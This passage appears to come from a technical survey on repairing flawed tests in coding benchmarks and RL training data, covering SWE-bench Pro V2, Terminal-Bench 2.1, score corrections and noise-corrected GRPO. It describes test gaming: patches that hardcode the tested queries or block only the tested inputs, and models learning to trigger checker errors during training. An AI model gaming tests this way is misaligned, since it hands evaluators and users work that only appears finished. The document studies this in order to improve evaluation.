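Once someone has found a flawed test, the maintainers can remove the task, rewrite its prompt, loosen the test or add tests. Removing the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` would discard a realistic feature request. A new prompt could name the function, which is fair but gives away part of the design. Looser tests could check the finished diagram instead of the function, but they might accept wrong diagrams. Extra tests wouldn't stop correct patches from failing, but they would help in the median example, where program B passes because no test uses a list of even length.

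| Repair | Effect on a benchmark | Effect on a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the task | Old results on the other tasks stay valid, but the mix of difficulty changes | Fewer tasks to learn from |
| Rewrite the prompt | Models have to attempt the task again, and it may become easier | Correct rollouts can earn a reward, but too much detail gives the solution away |
| Loosen a test | Maintainers can regrade saved answers, and scores can only rise | More correct rollouts earn a reward, and perhaps more wrong ones |
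| Add tests | Maintainers can regrade saved answers, and all-or-nothing scores can only fall | Fewer wrong rollouts earn a reward, but the new tests may reject correct ones |

Removing tasks from a benchmark can change a model's score even if the verdict on every remaining task stays the same. Suppose the benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, for a score of 74%. The maintainers remove 5 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. If the model had solved the removed tasks at the same rates as the others, its score rises to about 79%, although it is no better at programming.

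Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task whose tests reject every rollout, so the task can be removed from training without loss. If the tests are only sometimes wrong, removing the task also removes correct verdicts that the model could have learned from.

### Model-written tests that fail on the reference

A language model can write a test in seconds, so adding tests may be a quick way to repair a flawed task. Rajan tried this with a three-step procedure on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that his audit had marked for repair. Three were the false alarms described earlier, and the other eight had real gaps.

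1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes tests that should fail on a particular wrong patch.
2. A program called the gate runs each test on the gold patch. It discards any test that fails there, and the model tries again.
3. A model judge reads each surviving test and decides, by a majority of three votes, whether it would catch the wrong patch.

Rajan also ran the procedure without the gate and in two other variations. He then ran every judged test on the gold patch and the wrong patch to check whether the judge was right.

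Most of the new tests were faulty. The gate checked 111 of them, of which 40 passed on the gold patch, 65 failed, and six raised errors or didn't run. Failures made up 61.9% of the 105 clear results, and adding any of the failing tests to the suite would have made it reject the gold patch. Rajan examined six faulty tests that the judge had endorsed in the run without the gate and found a definite bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

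As noted earlier, 30 of the judge's 61 checkable verdicts in these runs were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in the other 16 it passed on both patches and so did not distinguish them. The gate prevents failures on the gold patch, but even with it the judge was wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts.

A task counts as repaired only if the new tests catch every wrong patch found for it, so a few incorrect verdicts can make the result wrong. In the run without the gate, the judge reported that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

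With the gate, the judge reported five repairs and the tests confirmed two. In that run, however, Rajan's software read patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches it targeted were not the ones he had verified. Another script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and then ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message. The first version of the paper relied on the judge and reported nine of the 11 tasks repaired, a figure that the survey by Gupta and Joshi repeats.

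Eight tasks are too few to compare the variations, and Sonnet 4 is an older model. Rajan later repaired training data on a larger scale, keeping only tests that caught the wrong patch when run. He got a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. Models can therefore write useful repairs if someone runs the tests to decide which to keep.

### Checking a new test from both sides

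Under the rule that follows from Rajan's experiment, a new test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong answer it is meant to catch. A test that raises an error or doesn't run counts as a failure.

For the median task, a test that expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] meets both conditions, since program A passes and program B fails. A test that expects 3 for the same list doesn't meet the first condition, and a test that expects 4 for [2, 4, 6] doesn't meet the second because B passes it too. Checking only one condition is common. *Arctic-SWE*, for example, at first didn't check that its new tests caught the incorrect patches.

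Writing tests that accept correct patches and also reject incorrect ones seems to be hard for models. Rajan cites an evaluation called SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites did both.

Even a test that meets both conditions can be too strict. Suppose the new median test also requires the exact error message that program A gives for an empty list. A passes and B fails, but the test would reject another correct program with a different message. Finding this flaw requires a second correct solution, written independently. Contest sites have thousands of such solutions, but most repository tasks have only the merged fix. SWE-ABS generated variations of the gold patch for this purpose, but 53 tasks still had to be corrected by hand.

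### Cleaner verdicts from fewer problems

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had many human solutions for each problem and could check both sides on a large scale. They wanted to reward programs for speed, which makes no sense if the tests accept fast but incorrect programs. They started with the 12,275 problems in AlphaCode's dataset and applied these rules.

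1. They ran the human solutions on the original tests again to confirm which were correct.
2. A language model wrote 10 input generators per problem, and each generator produced 15 candidate tests. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output.
3. They dropped tests that caused too many timeouts or errors, and solutions whose results contradicted their labels.
4. They dropped problems with few correct solutions or with too many wrong solutions that still passed.

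If a solution labelled correct fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable for this kind of grading. Chambon and colleagues often couldn't tell which, and chose cleaner labels over more data, which left them with 2,723 problems, or 22%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 20% of wrong ones, and a stricter suite accepts 80% of correct programs and 3% of wrong ones. The stricter suite is slightly worse as measured by J, which falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Rad and colleagues' formula for the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is more useful for comparing the two suites.

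| Share of the model's answers that are correct | Lenient suite | Stricter suite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.78 | 2.49 |
| 90% | 2.95 | 1.72 |

The stricter suite gives a much clearer signal on hard problems but a much weaker one on easy problems. A repair that helps early in training could therefore slow learning later, when the model solves most problems.

### SWE-bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work. Their main rule was that the instructions had to state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. The engineers never changed a test to match the instructions. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task.

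| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| The grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task from the email program Tutanota, the instructions specified which block of error-handling code to change. The revised instructions specify only which error the program must report. Another task, from the flipt project, requires a cache, but the tests cover only its error handling, so a cache that never stores anything passes. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, so they discarded tasks like this, except for one, to which they added a single check.

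To validate a new prompt, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new prompt alone. The prompt went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is better evidence than the prompt writer's opinion, but it doesn't catch prompts that give too much away.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also released a subset of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They chose these tasks partly because models had failed them, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the full set.

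For each of the 642 tasks, at least one of the systems passed the tests, which Dan and colleagues regard as independent confirmation that all the tasks are solvable. But a wrong patch can also pass, as happened on 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan attacked. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to block untrusted arguments but blocked only the two used in the tests. On 35 more tasks, an attacking patch passed, but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was correct.

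These gaps are a predictable result of not changing the tests. The engineers could remove a weakly tested task if they noticed it, but any weak tests they missed stayed the same. As with Rajan's other attacks, the rate doesn't measure how many of Opus 5's passes are wrong.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, repaired flawed tasks instead of removing them. Their 6 May release post announced fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in more detail.

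In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. For example, one task asked for a faster database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte. The repair added this requirement to the instructions.

Twelve tasks (nine, according to the release post) had broken because something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, changed after its release. Eight had too little time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault. Tight resource limits, like over-strict tests, can fail a correct solution. The maintainers raised each limit that was too low to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed.

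AI agents proposed repairs, but people decided which to accept. The agents' workflow matched the final list of repairs with a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. The maintainers repaired 28 tasks, so these figures imply that the workflow flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the repaired ones, and missed the other eight. The workflow also helped produce the list, so the figures don't measure how well it would find flaws on its own.

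Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 changed the most, gaining about 12 points. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards.

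The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents gained little from tests that now accepted correct solutions, and some repairs made the tests stricter. The earlier formula for scores predicts this pattern, because false rejections lower scores most for the models that solve the most tasks.

Like SWE-bench Pro V2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 mainly fixed tests that failed correct work. Rajan found four wrong solutions that had passed on Terminal-Bench 2, and version 2.1 fixes none of these cases. One task was to write a program that draws random samples from a given distribution. The submitted program goes wrong on lopsided distributions, but the test uses only a symmetrical one.

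### Correcting a benchmark score

If the error rates are known, one can correct a score without repairing any test. The earlier formula, score = f + Jp, includes the rate of false passes, f. Solving it for p, the share of tasks truly solved, gives

p = (score − f) / J.

When both error rates are 10%, J is 0.8, and a score of 0.58 corresponds to a true share of (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.60, as in the earlier example.

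The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the false rejection rate, r, were 15% instead of 10%, the same score would give 0.64, and if it were 5%, about 0.56. Estimating r requires collecting correct answers and counting how many the tests reject. With 50 correct answers and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about four points, so an error of five points in r is likely. Dividing by J also increases the score's own margin of error, by a quarter in this case.

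Error rates measured on some models may not hold for another. Correcting for Datacurve's error rates on SWE-bench Pro (8.5% false passes and 24% false rejections) would raise GPT-5.5's score from 58.6% to about 74%, but it would raise Claude Mythos 5's from 80.3% to an impossible 106%. Even a perfect model should score only 76% under these rates, so the tests must reject fewer of Mythos 5's correct patches or accept more of its wrong ones. Copied or remembered solutions would have that effect.

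Using the same pair of rates for every model also can't correct their ranking, because the formula adjusts every score in the same way. In the earlier example, Model X truly solves more tasks than Model Y (60% to 55%), but Y scores higher because the tests accept more of its wrong answers. Correcting both scores with the average false-pass rate of 15% gives 55% for X and 61% for Y, so Y still leads. Correcting each score with that model's own rate gives the true values.

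Auditing samples of each model's passing and failing answers removes the need to estimate f and r. Suppose that 58% of a model's answers pass, and the audit finds that 54 in every 58 passing answers and 6 in every 42 failing answers are correct. The model then solves 54% + 6% = 60% of the tasks. This method can't give an impossible result, but it requires a separate audit for each model and reliable judgments of the sampled answers.

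### Why the same correction cancels out in GRPO

Applying the same formula to the reward for each rollout has no effect in standard GRPO. The formula replaces the observed reward x with (x − f) / J, so that correct answers receive a reward of 1 on average and wrong answers receive 0.

Let m be the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. After the correction, the mean is (m − f) / J and the standard deviation is s / J, if J is positive. The new advantage is therefore

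[(x − f)/J − (m − f)/J] / (s/J) = (x − m) / s,

which is the old one. For example, suppose three of eight rollouts pass and there are 10% errors each way. The correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.125 and −0.125, but the advantages remain +1.29 and −0.77. Giving each task its own error rates doesn't help either, because GRPO compares only rollouts on the same task.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting corrected values directly into the update, in place of the normalised advantages. Its backward correction uses (x − f) / J, which requires both error rates and becomes unstable when J is small. Its forward correction requires only r, and gives each passing answer a weight of r and each failing answer a weight of r − 1.

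If tests fail 10% of correct answers and pass 10% of wrong ones, the forward weights are +0.1 for a pass and −0.9 for a fail. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so its average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average weight is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.8, which is −J. On average, training therefore discourages wrong answers and neither encourages nor discourages correct ones. The rate of false passes changes only the size of the penalty on wrong answers.

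To estimate r during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the small model rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and marks six as correct. About 60 of the 600 rejections would then be wrong, so r is about 60 / (400 + 60), or 13%. The estimate assumes that the small model's labels are right and that all 400 accepted answers are correct.

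### Where the gains come from

Neither correction identifies which verdicts are wrong. With fixed error rates, the forward weight is the observed reward minus 0.9, and the backward value is 1.25 times the difference between the observed reward and 0.1. In this kind of training, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, so both corrections give an average update in the same direction as uncorrected rewards would without normalisation.

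The gains over ordinary GRPO must come from something else that changes along with the correction. Leaving out the normalisation changes how much each question counts and lets groups with equal rewards affect the model. If all eight rollouts fail, GRPO gives them no weight, while the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.9. The constants also affect how much the updates vary by chance. To isolate these effects, one could train on the raw rewards with the same unnormalised update.

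Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training, when the checker rejected answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) still compares answers within a group but scales their advantages differently. It estimates the error rates and uses them to estimate the standard deviation that the rewards would have had without errors, then scales the advantages by this instead of the observed standard deviation. All advantages in a group change by the same factor, so a wrong answer that passes still has a positive advantage, and only the weight of one question relative to another changes. If the tests accept 20% of wrong answers and reject no correct ones, the correction multiplies the advantages by about 1.9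 on a question that the model solves 10% of the time, and by 1.1 on one that it solves 90% of the time.

The scale matters when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. According to El Mansouri and colleagues, accuracy on a question then settles where

p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−J / (β√(q(1 − q))))).

Here p₀ is the accuracy before training, β is the strength of the penalty and q = f + Jp, as before. (This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.) With p₀ = 20% and a deliberately strong penalty of β = 1, accuracy settles at about 68% without errors, and at about 58% if the tests accept 20% of wrong answers. A correction that uses the right error rates restores the original balance between reward and penalty, so accuracy again settles at about 68%.

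El Mansouri and colleagues report that correcting the verdicts of existing reward models produced gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. They had to estimate the error rates from a set of labelled answers. They also trained without the usual limit on update size, so some of the benefit might disappear in a more typical set-up.

Both methods assume random errors. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed on wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against an error that the model can learn to trigger. Judging by their formulas, both would probably fail, since they still favour an answer containing "python" if the checker accepts it.

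### What benchmarks could report

Readers can correct a score or judge a repair only if they know what the maintainers found. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a description of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed. The description would also cover the unstated details that the tests require, the precautions against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part would also get its own score.

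Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gives a score of 73.1% on the "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark without describing how the tasks were chosen or checked. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its two SWE-bench audits without listing the tasks it judged flawed. Without that list, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks or check OpenAI's judgments.

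If maintainers published a list of every unstated function name, it would soon enter the training data of new models, which could then pass those tests from memory. Maintainers could instead publish the list when they repair or retire the tasks. Until then, they could report only the number of affected tasks and each model's scores with and without them.

A repaired benchmark needs a version number, because scores from before and after a repair aren't comparable. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench introduced a numbering scheme that shows which old results are still usable. A change in the first number means the tasks or resources have changed and agents have to be rerun. A change in the second means only the grading has changed, so regrading saved work is enough. A change in the third leaves old results valid. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so it required new runs, while version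 4.1 corrected only the tests.

The report should also state the time limits. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex software than in Terminus-2, a simpler agent. With limits 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. The standard score therefore partly measures speed, which matters only to some users.

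For training, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the checker's exact version and configuration, and its rates of false passes and false rejections on the model's own answers. They would measure these rates at the start and end of training, since a model may learn to trigger errors that were rare at first. They also recommend plotting a more trustworthy measure of success next to the training reward. If the reward keeps rising after the other measure stops, the model may be learning to satisfy the tests without solving the tasks.
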